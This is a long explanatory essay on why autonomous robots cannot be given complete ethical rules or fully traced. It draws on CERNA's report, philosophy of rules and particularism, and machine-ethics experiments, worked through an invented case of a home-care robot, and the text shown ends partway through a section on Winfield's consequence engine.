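# Why autonomous robots cannot be given complete ethical rules or be fully traced

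## What it means to give a robot rules and to trace what it does

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, chooses and acts in a changing environment without continuous human control. A driverless car is one, because it has to tell pedestrians from lamp posts, brake in time and find another way round a closed road. An automatic metro train is not, because it only speeds up and slows down along a rail by a fixed logic. Once autonomous robots work among people, they should act on ethical rules, and someone should be able to find out afterwards what they did and why. But CERNA, a French advisory commission on research ethics in computing, wrote in *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014) that roboticists know they cannot give an autonomous robot perfectly adequate ethical rules or trace its behaviour completely.

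The strength of that claim depends on what "rule", "tracing" and "impossible" mean, and people use all three loosely. "Autonomous" is easier to define. Philosophers often reserve it for the self-government that makes a person responsible for what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes this strong notion from a technical one, in which a system can be autonomous from human control to some degree. Only the technical notion applies to the robots in question. Within it, CERNA distinguishes operational autonomy, which concerns moving and acting, from decisional autonomy, which concerns choosing what to do. An aircraft autopilot has only operational autonomy, since it corrects for wind but cannot pick another destination. The Mars rovers have a little decisional autonomy, since they compute their own safe path around rocks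 towards a goal that controllers on Earth have set.

### An invented case

In this invented case, Irene is 81 and lives alone with a home-care robot, a wheeled machine with a camera, microphones, a speaker and a line to a call centre. At 8 p.m. the robot reminds her to take her medicine. She refuses. It repeats the reminder once, she refuses again, and it stops asking. At 2:10 a.m. she gets up in the dark and falls in the hallway. The robot does not call for help until 2:50 a.m., forty minutes later. Nobody knows whether the missed medicine had anything to do with the fall.

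CERNA defines a robot by its capacity to acquire data through sensors, interpret the data, decide on actions and carry them out. Engineers often shorten this to "sense, plan, act", and the robot repeats the cycle many times a minute.

Suppose first that engineers wrote the whole program by hand. At ten past two the microphones turn a thud into an electrical signal, and the camera delivers an almost black image. One routine compares the thud with stored values and labels it "heavy object". Another looks for the outline of a body and puts the probability that the dark shape is a person on the floor at 0.6; the rest goes to "laundry". Then comes the decision. The engineers wrote that above 0.8 the robot calls the centre, and that between 0.3 and 0.8 it drives closer, asks a question aloud and checks again. So the wheels turn and the speaker plays "Are you all right?" Irene is dazed and does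 not answer. The cycle repeats with fresh readings, and the estimate hovers around 0.7 until she moves an arm, the figure passes 0.8 and the call goes out. (A real robot would usually also have a faster, reactive layer that links sensors almost directly to motors, because planning is too slow to stop the wheels before they reach her hand.)

Someone who reads this program can find the line that caused the delay, but it is harder to tell why that line uses 0.8 instead of 0.65. Perhaps a tester chose the higher number after seeing too many false alarms.

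Suppose the same robot instead has a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten instructions. The developers ran it through thousands of simulated nights. After each one, the training procedure adjusted millions of numbers inside the program to make prompt calls after real falls more likely and needless calls less likely. On Irene's night, the program receives the same thud and the same black image. By multiplying and adding, it computes a score of 0.55 for waiting and 0.45 for calling, so the robot waits. No line of the program contains a threshold for falls, and there may be no part that corresponds to "person on the floor". Anyone with access can print out all the numbers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even an expert will typically not know which pattern in the data such a program has picked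 up.

Training mostly happens at design time, when people build the robot, rather than at run time, when it operates. Some controllers keep learning at run time, so the program controlling the robot when it waited in the hallway may differ from the one the manufacturer tested.

### Built-in rules and rules for makers

Two kinds of ethical rule could apply in Irene's story. A built-in rule is one the robot applies when it chooses an action, such as "after two refusals, stop asking". A rule for makers is one for the people who design, sell or use robots to follow, such as "test the fall detector in the dark, and tell buyers how often it fails". Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 story, are written as built-in rules; the first forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. In September 2010, a working group of two British research councils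 instead wrote five principles for makers. The roboticist Winfield quotes them in *The Ethical Roboticist*; the second begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents."

When a rule is addressed to a robot's makers, they can use judgement to fill in what it leaves open. Under the same British principle, robots should respect laws and rights, including privacy, "as far as is practicable", and an engineer applying it can visit the flat, consult a nurse and change her mind. By contrast, a rule built into the robot has to work through sensor readings and computations. The robot cannot follow "Respect her refusal" until someone has specified which sounds count as a refusal and how long it holds. In the lexicon of its report, CERNA attributes the difficulty of moral programs to these two steps, applying a general principle to the robot's situation and interpreting the data that the principle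 needs. Its example is a military robot that would have to tell a combatant from a non-combatant.

Some machines behave acceptably without applying any ethical rule. In 2006, the philosopher James Moor called such machines implicit ethical agents and gave a safe autopilot as an example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A home robot with motors too weak to bruise anyone would be another. This kind of safety comes from good design, guided by rules for the people who build the machines.

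A rule set is complete if it gives an acceptable verdict in every situation the robot can meet, with no further judgement needed. "Call an ambulance at every noise" is not complete, because it gives a verdict for every night but a bad one for most nights. CERNA expected much less of the rules for home robots. It said that engineers can program rules of moral conduct, but that these will necessarily be rudimentary. In the simplest version it describes, the robot performs certain actions only after the user or an operator has confirmed them in a dialogue. This works at eight in the evening, when Irene can say no, but at ten past two she cannot answer. CERNA told designers always to consider the case in which no exchange with a human is possible and the robot has classed the situation as a probable emergency.

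### Four things people call tracing

"Tracing" is more ambiguous than "rule", because different professions use it to mean different things. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering, quotes several official definitions. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and the task that fulfils it. A security principle from NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as the ability to trace an action to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken", which makes it a matter of accountability. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) reports that one scholar, Lindberg, counted twelve subtypes of accountability and cautioned against assuming that findings about one are relevant to another. The same caution applies to tracing, and it helps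 to distinguish four things.

A record is the stored data about what the robot sensed, computed and did. A reconstruction is an account of what caused an action, drawn from the record. An explanation describes an action in a way that a particular person can understand and use. Responsibility tracing links an outcome to a person who can fairly be asked to answer for it. Full tracing would mean a complete record, reconstruction, explanation and responsibility tracing for every action the robot takes.

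Each of these can succeed while the next one fails. For example, a complete record of what the robot did may not be enough to reconstruct what happened that night. Irene's robot might carry an ethical black box, a recorder modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such a device. Even if the recorder stored every reading and computation, a door could have hidden half of the hallway from the camera. The record would then not show whether the thud was Irene falling or a coat stand falling twenty minutes before she did.

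Investigators therefore bring in evidence from outside the machine. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) works through a fictional case close to Irene's, in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home with a robot in the flat. The robot's data showed that it had been losing its connection to the home's central hub on and off for 24 hours, including around the time of the fall, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. Other evidence showed that Rose had not put on her alarm bracelet that day and, judging by her condition when the paramedics arrived, was probably too weak to make herself heard by a robot more than two metres away. A paramedic remembered the robot moving between the living area and the kitchen, while a cleaner thought it had mostly stayed in the living room but could not really remember. In a later exercise, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident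 and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident with a wearable robot while other volunteers investigated, combining interviews with logged data to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. These staged cases illustrate the method but do not show how often it would succeed after a real accident.

Suppose the reconstruction succeeds. The engineers load the stored readings into a copy of the learned controller, and it waits again, as it did that night. When they brighten the image a little, it calls at once. They conclude that, with these readings, the program waited because the image was dark. Irene's daughter asks why the robot left her mother on the floor, and they show her 0.55 and 0.45. The answer is accurate, but she can do nothing with it. The engineer, the call-centre operator and the daughter need different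 explanations.

With some effort they explain to her that the robot could not tell a person from a heap of laundry in the dark, and that its makers had trained it to avoid false alarms. She understands, and she can act on the explanation by leaving a lamp on. It is harder to say who is responsible for the forty minutes. The developers weighted the training against false alarms, but the care company had asked for that after complaints from other clients, and whoever installed the robot never checked the hallway at night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes responsibility in such cases as distributed over many actors, and reports the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which neither a human nor the machine may be responsible. It sensibly adds that we do not normally assume that someone is responsible for every event. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points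 to an earlier obstacle, which is that in a complex system of people and machines it may be hard even to identify which task the robot was performing.

The four do not always build on one another, though. Under the fifth British principle, someone should assign legal responsibility for each robot to a person, which can happen on the day of sale. Irene's daughter would then know whom to sue before anyone had read the log.

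### What CERNA asked for

These distinctions help to explain an apparent contradiction in CERNA's own texts. *CERNA Mission and Context* (Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues, 2017) summarised the French report in English for a robotics magazine. It says that robot behaviour "must be traced" to analyse malfunctions and to report liabilities after damage or injury. It then recommends that researchers develop tools that help to explain behaviour, "even if this is done only in a limited way", and its conclusion calls perfect tracing an unreachable goal. On a quick reading, these passages seem to impose a duty, excuse researchers from meeting it in full, and then admit that nobody can meet it.

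The French text is more careful than the summary, which has "must be traced". CERNA wrote that it is important to have a trace ("une trace") from which people can analyse the causes of a malfunction. It uses "must" in its recommendation, where researchers must build in tracing tools from the start of the design, and these tools must make it possible to work out explanations, even limited ones ("même limitées"), for experts, operators and users. CERNA can therefore, without contradiction, demand a record good enough to support some reconstruction while accepting that the explanations may be limited.

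But the report's lexicon uses both "traçabilité" and "traçage" for the explanation of the robot's decisions and actions. If a robot went round an obstacle on the left, for example, one should be able to trace the calculation that led it there and understand the reason. Under that definition, CERNA wants the same thing it calls limited, and readers have to work out from the context which sense is meant. Chatila (2015), who had led the working group behind the report, kept only the explanation in *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics*, slides for a workshop in Vienna, and intended it only for the operator.

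CERNA considered a home robot like Irene's, which can perform first aid and can estimate, within limits, whether to start on its own initiative. Such a robot may misread the scene and intervene wrongly, so CERNA says its designers should provide "excellent" tracing of the switch into rescue mode, to improve the robot and to settle responsibility. Irene's robot made the opposite mistake by not switching. A designer who followed this advice literally might log every rescue but keep no record of the forty minutes in which no rescue began.

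### Three strengths of "cannot"

A claim that something cannot be done can mean at least three things, from strongest to weakest. It can mean that the thing is logically impossible, because doing it would involve a contradiction, so no future machine could do it. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. It can mean that the thing is physically impossible, because the laws of nature rule it out even though it involves no contradiction. A sensor of unlimited precision is impossible in this sense. Or it can mean that the thing is possible but too expensive in practice. One ordinary high-definition camera at 30 frames a second produces about 16 terabytes of uncompressed images a day. Irene's robot could keep all of them, but no care company would pay for the storage at current prices, which may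 fall.

CERNA's lexicon gives three reasons why tracing is difficult, and one falls under each heading. The theory of computability shows that explaining a program's result is not always possible, which is a logical limit. The input data are sometimes imprecise, which is at least partly a physical limit. The effects of the numerical constants inside an algorithm, like the 0.8 in Irene's robot, are sometimes hard to spell out, which is a matter of labour. The logical limit needs the most careful reading, because "not always possible" means that no method works for all programs. Engineers may still be able to explain what this robot did on this night, and with the hand-written program they plainly could.

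CERNA gives no such list for the claim about ethical rules. Its conclusion uses the word "impossible" and attributes the knowledge to roboticists, and its lexicon names two difficulties without arguing that nobody could overcome them. CERNA does not specify which of the three strengths, if any, "impossible" has in the conclusion.

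## Why no list of ethical rules covers every case

CERNA's claim about ethical rules still needs an argument. Philosophers of law and ethics have supplied the parts of one, although most of them were thinking of judges and ordinary people, not machines. Put together, the parts make this argument:

1. Ethical rules use general terms, such as "harm" or "refusal".
2. However carefully people define those terms, new cases turn up in which the definition does not settle whether the rule applies, or settles it in a way that the people who wrote it would reject.
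3. Some cases fall under two rules that require incompatible actions.
4. A rule for ranking the others does not remove the problem. If the ranking is rigid, it sometimes gives a bad verdict. If it depends on circumstances, it has to describe them in general terms, and then premises 2 and 3 apply to it as well.
5. Any list that people write is finite, so at some point there is no further rule to consult.

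It follows that some cases call for judgement that the list does not contain, so the list is not complete.

Suppose the engineers of Irene's robot give it two rules, "Respect Irene's refusals" and "Prevent harm to Irene". At eight in the evening, she refuses her medicine.

### New cases

An engineer can write some rules using measurements instead of general terms. "Call the centre if her skin temperature falls below 30 degrees" leaves little to interpret. But Irene can also come to harm from thirst, a gas leak or a caller who talks her out of her savings, and each of these would need its own measurement. To cover harms the engineer has not thought of, the rules still need a general word like "harm". Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* that most important legal and ethical norms are "too context-sensitive, vague,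 and underspecified" to be of much use unless those who apply them can reason for themselves.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot settle all such questions beforehand because they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and so have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. When the toy car turns up, the meaning of "vehicle" does not decide the case, and somebody has to choose between a quiet park and the child's fun.

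The same is true of the word "refusal." If Irene says "no" to her sister on the phone and the robot takes it as an answer about the pills, the robot has misheard the situation, and better sensing could fix that. Suppose instead that an infection has left her confused, and she says "no" because she believes the pills belong to her late husband. The robot may catch every word and even detect the fever, but it would still be unclear whether this is the kind of refusal the rule protects, because the engineers were thinking of a clear-headed woman who dislikes her medicine. Schieman, who examines what autonomous weapons would need to follow law, lists "semantic variation" as one of the three main difficulties, along with the heterogeneity of rules and the demands of global reasoning.

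Hart thought that most cases were plain, and he criticised legal scholars who concluded from the hard ones that rules settle nothing. So premise 2 supports the claim that some cases remain open, but not that many do. Nobody can prove that there will always be another open case, but one is enough to make a rule set incomplete. Hart's second reason makes it likely that a robot that spends years in somebody's home will meet one.

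### Conflicts between rules

Rules can also conflict when they are clear. Suppose Irene is lucid and refuses a heart medicine she needs. It is clear that she has refused and that the likely result is harm, so a rule to respect refusals conflicts with a rule to prevent harm.

Whether this conflict is a contradiction depends on what a moral rule is. *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two conceptions. On the absolute conception, "don't break promises" means that every act of promise-breaking is wrong, whatever reasons there are in its favor. If two absolute principles require opposite things in the same case, they cannot both be true, so one must be rejected. On the contributory conception, the principle means only that breaking a promise counts against an action, so several principles can apply to the same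 case without contradiction.

W. D. Ross worked out the best-known contributory theory in 1930. He listed "prima facie duties", among them keeping promises, being just and not causing harm. Each duty always counts, but another may outweigh it. In Irene's case, one duty favors leaving her alone and another favors pressing her. Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). He left that decision to a considered opinion about the case. A robot with Ross's list could therefore identify the duties on each side, but the list would not determine what it should do.

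Asimov ranked his laws, but a conflict can still arise inside the First Law. Under his ranking, a robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The robot must therefore override Irene's refusal if obeying it would let her come to harm. But the First Law forbids both injuring a human being and letting one come to harm. Suppose Irene's robot has an arm, its phone line is dead, and she is lying on a cold floor with a broken hip. If the robot drags her to the carpet, it injures her further, and if it leaves her there, she becomes dangerously cold. The law forbids both courses and does not rank them. Asimov's stories depend on such failures, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that he never claimed the laws could cope with everything. It reports the standard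 view of them as "important but insufficient".

The philosopher Bernard Gert proposed ten moral rules: do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom, deprive of pleasure, deceive or cheat; keep your promises, obey the law and do your duty. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, point out that a robot's promise to keep a secret may conflict with the rule against deceiving. Keeping quiet does not always avoid the conflict. Suppose a robot messages Irene's daughter every evening with the time Irene took her medicine. One day Irene skips her dose, and the robot promises not to tell her daughter. Filling in a time that evening would deceive the daughter, but leaving it blank would reveal the skipped dose and break the promise.

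Alaieri and Vellino present Gert's rules as binding whatever the consequences, and conclude that robots would need another mechanism for dilemmas. But Gert thought a person may break a rule if an impartial, rational person could favour letting everyone know that breaking it is allowed in that kind of situation. He accepted that impartial, rational people will sometimes disagree about this. His system therefore includes a procedure for hard cases, which is to use judgement.

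Rules cannot conflict if the list has only one. The obvious candidate is act utilitarianism, which tells an agent to do whatever brings about the most good overall. According to a text from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anderson and colleagues showed that a program can compute right action from the hedonistic version, which counts only pleasure and pain, in a way that is "consistent, complete and practical". For each possible action, the program adds up the pleasure and pain it would cause to everyone affected, each weighted by its probability, and then picks the action with the highest total.

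Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping the dose gives Irene a 2 per cent chance of a harm of 500 units, an expected loss of 10. Pressing her to take it is certain to humiliate her. By this method, the robot should press her if the humiliation counts as 8 units, but leave her alone if it counts as 12. The arithmetic always gives an answer, but somebody must first decide how much the humiliation counts, and the rule "maximise pleasure" does not settle that. Ross would add that her refusal matters for reasons other than how she feels about being overruled.

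Many utilitarians would not be troubled by this, because they never meant the principle as an instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates principles that explain why actions are right from principles that guide people in choosing. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but it is useless for deciding which stocks to buy. A robot needs principles that guide its choices, and the utilitarian principle could be true without being one of them.

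### Ranking the rules

A rigid ranking of the rules settles every conflict between them, but sometimes in an unacceptable way. If preventing harm comes first, the robot will overrule Irene about the pills, and also about drinking a glass of wine or going out without a scarf, because each does her a little harm. The robot will let her send the ambulance away while she is bleeding and delirious if respecting refusals comes first.

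The engineers will therefore prefer a ranking with conditions, such as "her refusal wins unless the harm is serious and she is not thinking clearly". This rule is better, but it adds two general terms that also need interpreting. It doesn't specify whether a 2 per cent higher risk of a stroke is serious, or whether Irene is thinking clearly when she knows what day it is but is muddled about what the pills are for. It also doesn't cover harm to others, such as the danger to her neighbours if she refuses to let anyone turn off a leaking gas stove. Hart had noticed the same problem in law. Lawyers have canons for interpreting unclear statutes, but the canons are also written in general terms that lawyers have to interpret.

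Dancy illustrates the process with promises. Having promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless what was promised is immoral, so the rule needs an exception. Then someone points out that a promise made under duress may not bind, so the rule needs another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that this battle "has no obvious stopping point", though he grants that people may eventually run out of objections, leaving a very long rule to which nobody can think of a counterexample. That concession is of limited use for a robot, because Irene might still supply a counterexample that nobody had thought of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual.

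Wittgenstein worried about a more general version of this regress. If following a rule always required a second rule for how to apply it, nobody could ever follow one. He thought people can follow rules because training and practice have taught them how to go on without consulting anything further. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, apply his discussion to moral rules for machines. They accept that one can encode such rules and treat them computationally. The argument about Irene's robot is consistent with this, since it allows that engineers can write the rules down but holds that in some cases a written rule will not determine what the robot should do.

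### Whether anyone could write the list

John McDowell gave the argument its strongest form in a 1979 paper on virtue. He argued that if a thoughtful person tried to reduce her sense of what virtue requires to a code, however subtle, cases would inevitably turn up in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. This need not mean that she had changed her mind, because no formula could have captured everything she knew about right and wrong. On McDowell's view, one knows what to do "by being a certain kind of person", someone who sees situations in a distinctive way.

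It describes an experienced nurse well, who notices that tonight's "no" is different from last night's. But generalists (philosophers who think that morality rests on principles) have pointed out a gap in the argument. A native speaker can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar may follow rules that she couldn't state. The nurse's judgement may likewise follow principles that nobody has written down yet.

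Dancy goes further than McDowell and much further than Ross. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of one action may count against another, or not count at all. This view is called holism about reasons. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red, but if I know I have taken a drug that swaps red and blue, I have a reason to believe it is blue. Irene's refusals could work this way. Last spring she told her doctor, "When I have a fever I say no to everything. If that happens, ring my daughter." On a feverish evening, her refusal is then a reason to call her daughter and no reason to leave her in peace.

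Holism would make the engineers' work harder, since even "a refusal always counts for something" could fail, but it would not show that the work is impossible. The fever case has an explanation, which the engineers can write into the rule. Several generalists have replied to Dancy in this way, arguing that reasons may depend on context in ways that people can codify. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons*, also doubts that everything varies with context, and offers as an example the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. The argument against complete rules does not need Dancy's holism, the most disputed of the four views, because Ross's contributory principles already leave the overall verdict to judgement.

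The argument's conclusion is close to a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls principled particularism and attributes to Richard Holton. On this view, each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge disagree, arguing that a wise person can judge well across the full range of new situations only if a finite number of considerations matter and the conditions that make them matter or stop mattering follow regular patterns. If they are right, premise 4 is false and a finite list exists. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge exaggerate how reliable wise people are. Mark Schroeder thinks a more modest kind of wisdom needs no exceptionless principles, and others treat wisdom as a skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. The dispute is unsettled, but McKeever and Ridge have argued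 only that a list must exist and have not produced one that an engineer could install.

A complete list of rules is also logically possible for any robot, in a limited sense. A robot's sensors can deliver only finitely many different readings, and the robot will run for finitely many years, so it has a finite number of possible histories of readings. A being with unlimited time could write down the best action for each history, producing a finite table with no general terms. Two situations can produce the same readings, so the table could give only the best action on the evidence.

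But the table would be useless, because nobody could build a memory large enough to hold it. A black-and-white image of only 1,000 pixels can take 2 to the power of 1,000 forms, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, and each would need its own entry. The being would also have had to judge every entry. Philosophers on both sides accept that a similar giant catalogue of cases and verdicts must be possible for morality in general, because two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. They agree that the catalogue would not count as a set of moral principles, because it would explain nothing. When people say that nobody can write complete ethical rules, they should mean rules short enough for someone to write and check.

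Some writers look for a stronger result in mathematics. The blog (Roughly) Daily reports Elad Uzan's suggestion that Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness shows that deciding what is right will always be a human burden. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some statement about numbers neither provable nor refutable. A home robot's rules need not contain that much arithmetic. Even if they did, the theorem does not show that the undecided statement would match a moral question the robot could face, such as whether to ring Irene's daughter. *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) relies instead on Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem.

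Robert Sparrow raises a different objection in *Why machines cannot be moral*. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not for everyone who faces a similar situation, and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person making it. If Sparrow is right, even a list that gave good verdicts would be only a "shallow simulacrum of ethics". That may well be true of the robot, but Irene mainly needs it to ring at the right time, and his objection does not show that it cannot.

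### Rules that allow exceptions

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Ethical reasoning is different, because learning that Irene has a fever can overturn what seemed right before. Logicians have built systems that work more like ethical reasoning, and the most technical reply to the argument relies on them.

In Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, a rule has three parts: a condition, an assumption that the reasoner may make as long as nothing known contradicts it, and a conclusion. One for Irene's robot might be:

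*she refuses : she is thinking clearly / stop asking*

If she refuses and the robot has no information that she is confused, it concludes that it should stop asking. If it then learns that she is confused, it withdraws the conclusion, and nobody has to rewrite the rule. This answers part of premise 2, because an exception no longer makes a rule false.

Conflicts are harder. Add a second default:

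*she will come to harm : someone can still prevent it / keep asking*

If Irene is lucid and needs the medicine, both defaults apply and their conclusions conflict. Reiter's logic then produces two sets of conclusions, one in which the robot stops and one in which it goes on. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both sets contain, so it reaches no verdict about the pills, while a bolder one picks a set. John Horty, who has used default logic to model moral reasons, adds priorities between defaults and lets further defaults determine those priorities. This represents well how people argue about what matters more, but the defaults that set priorities can also conflict, as we would expect from premise 4.

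An exception that nobody foresaw does more damage. If the engineers never told the robot that a fever can cause confusion, it has no information against its assumption that Irene is thinking clearly, so it will stop asking, as the logic prescribes. Holton's way of hedging principles has the same limit. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other moral principle overrides this one given the facts. This version of the principle may have no exceptions, but before using it the robot would have to establish that nothing else overrides it, which was the hard part to begin with. Logics with exceptions can make a set of rules more adequate and much easier to revise, but they do not make it complete.

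### Principles learned from verdicts

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) summarises an objection to autonomous weapons from Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They argue that such a weapon would have to replicate human moral judgement, but would fall short because a machine can only follow its rules and no list of rules can capture that judgement. They do not rule out every use of such weapons, because making far fewer mistakes could outweigh the objection.

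Their claim about machines is an extra premise, which machine learning puts in doubt. Developers train a learned controller on thousands of examples with experienced people's verdicts, without writing a definition of "refusal", and the controller may come to respond to features that no one could have listed. In that case premise 1 does not apply to it, because its program contains no general ethical terms. It would be a little like Wittgenstein's trained rule-follower, who goes on correctly without consulting a further rule.

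Some researchers have tried to combine explicit rules with learning from cases. Susan and Michael Anderson gave a program cases in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment, along with the verdicts people considered correct. From these, the program derived the principle that a carer should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a major benefit. People can apply this principle to Irene and argue about it, which is a real advantage over a mass of numbers. But "fully autonomous" and "major benefit" are still general terms, and somebody has to decide whether tonight's refusal is fully autonomous before applying the principle.

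Another method skips principles and compares each new case with cases that people have already solved. Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro (2021), in *Randomized Classifiers vs Human Decision-Makers*, describe a proposal to place solved cases as points in a geometric space and to give each new case the verdict of the nearest one. They point out that somebody must first choose the dimensions of the space and the way to measure distance in it. A small invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Describe each case by two scores from 0 to 10, for the risk to Irene's health and for the firmness of her refusal:

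| Case | Risk | Firmness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved case A | 2 | 8 | Respect the refusal |
| Solved case B | 8 | 4 | Call a nurse |
| Tonight | 6 | 8 | ? |

In straight-line distance, tonight's case is 4 units from case A and about 4.5 from case B, so the robot respects the refusal. If the designers decide that risk matters twice as much and double the risk scale, the distances become 8 and about 5.7, and the robot calls a nurse. The solved cases do not determine which scale is right. Whoever chooses the scale decides how the robot will resolve the conflict between refusal and harm on every future evening, probably without having thought about most of them.

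Neural networks in effect set their own scale, but they too can generalise from solved cases in more than one way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that Marcello Guarini trained in 2006 on dilemmas with known answers so that it could solve new ones. It had trouble with cases that needed reclassifying, and Guarini admitted that reasoning from cases alone is not enough for machine ethics. Designers must also decide whose verdicts a system should learn. The encyclopedia criticises another system, MoralDM, because its designers counted a decision as correct when it agreed with the majority of people in psychological studies. The majority may be wrong, and experts disagree among themselves.

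A trained controller covers every case in the trivial sense that it always computes some output, but that output is not always acceptable. Tests can show that its outputs are acceptable on nights like those tested, which may be all Irene needs on most evenings. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes it as certain that robots will sometimes err, and concludes that designers should make them respond properly when people blame them. This would help a robot improve, but only after it has made a mistake.

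*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Lund, sets out the problems with using ethical theories in machine design. As an alternative to fixed rules, it proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue theory, the tradition McDowell was defending. A robot with well-trained dispositions might handle Irene better than one with a list of rules. If it did, that would support McDowell's claim that good judgement does not come from a code.

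### Narrow domains

Complete rules are easy to write for noughts and crosses, because the board has few positions and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Some robots work in settings almost this simple. A welding robot in a cage can have the rule "stop whenever anything breaks the light beam at the gate". The rule takes priority over everything else the robot does, and it depends only on whether the beam is broken, not on any general ethical term. Stopping is also nearly always an acceptable fallback, because it costs some money but hurts nobody.

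This reply denies premise 2, because the designers have closed the domain to new cases. The rules can fairly be called complete as long as the domain stays closed. Irene's flat, however, is open to new cases, since visitors come, she falls ill, and someone moves the furniture. More importantly, her robot has no harmless fallback. If it does nothing, she may lie on the floor for forty minutes. If it calls the centre whenever it is unsure, the centre may stop taking its calls seriously, and Irene may unplug it.

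Makers can still narrow what a home robot does. They could restrict Irene's to announcing the time of her medicine and leave the rest to people. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues discuss a robotic floor cleaner whose manufacturer cannot guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. They argue that this poses no ethical problem if the manufacturer clearly labels the cleaner for supervised use, so that a parent supplies the judgement it lacks. They doubt that this strategy can cover everything, because many present systems are already too complex for it and some machines should be able to depart from a rule, such as an autonomous vehicle that breaks a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident. Ruling this out to keep the domain simple would make the car more predictable but worse at handling such an emergency.

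### People have no complete rules either

The last reply is that, even if every premise is true, robots should not have to meet a standard that no human has met. Nurses, judges and parents have no complete set of rules either, and nobody bans them from looking after others.

Incomplete rules alone are not a reason to reject home-care robots, because a nurse's handbook is incomplete too and the same reasoning would rule out nurses. It is fairer to ask whether the robot does well enough compared with the help Irene would otherwise have, which may be none at ten past two in the morning. People can answer that only by observing how robots and carers perform.

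But incomplete rules affect a nurse and a robot differently. A good nurse often notices when the handbook does not fit, because she understands what the rule was for. She can depart from it or ring the doctor, and the next day Irene's daughter can ask her why. A robot with only the handbook in its program will treat a feverish Irene the same as a healthy one. The engineers can program it to ask a person whenever it is unsure, and often that will work. But they still have to specify what "unsure" means, and asking may not be enough, since the robot in the hallway did ask Irene whether she was all right.

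## What happened when rules were built into robots

In *Machine Ethics*, an overview from the end of the 2010s, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of robots applying ethical rules, all in laboratories and all with very limited ethics. One robot could decline an order if it calculated that obeying would harm it. Another monitored conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser, and might warn the adviser that the patient had once reacted badly to a medicine. Susan and Michael Anderson showed a third system's verdicts to five ethicists, whose agreement with it ranged from 75 to 100 per cent. The most contested question was whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment as final, the same question Irene's robot faces at eight in the evening.

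The demonstration that bears most directly on incomplete rules involved three small wheeled robots and a hole that did not exist.

### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot built with a consequence engine, a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and overrides it when necessary. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next, scores the predicted outcome for everyone present, and applies a rule to the scores to pick an action.

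Their example has a robot and a person both moving towards a hole in the ground. The robot can do four things, and the engine gives each outcome a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
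| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the scores for the human differ, so the robot takes the least dangerous action for her, which is to go right and bump into her.

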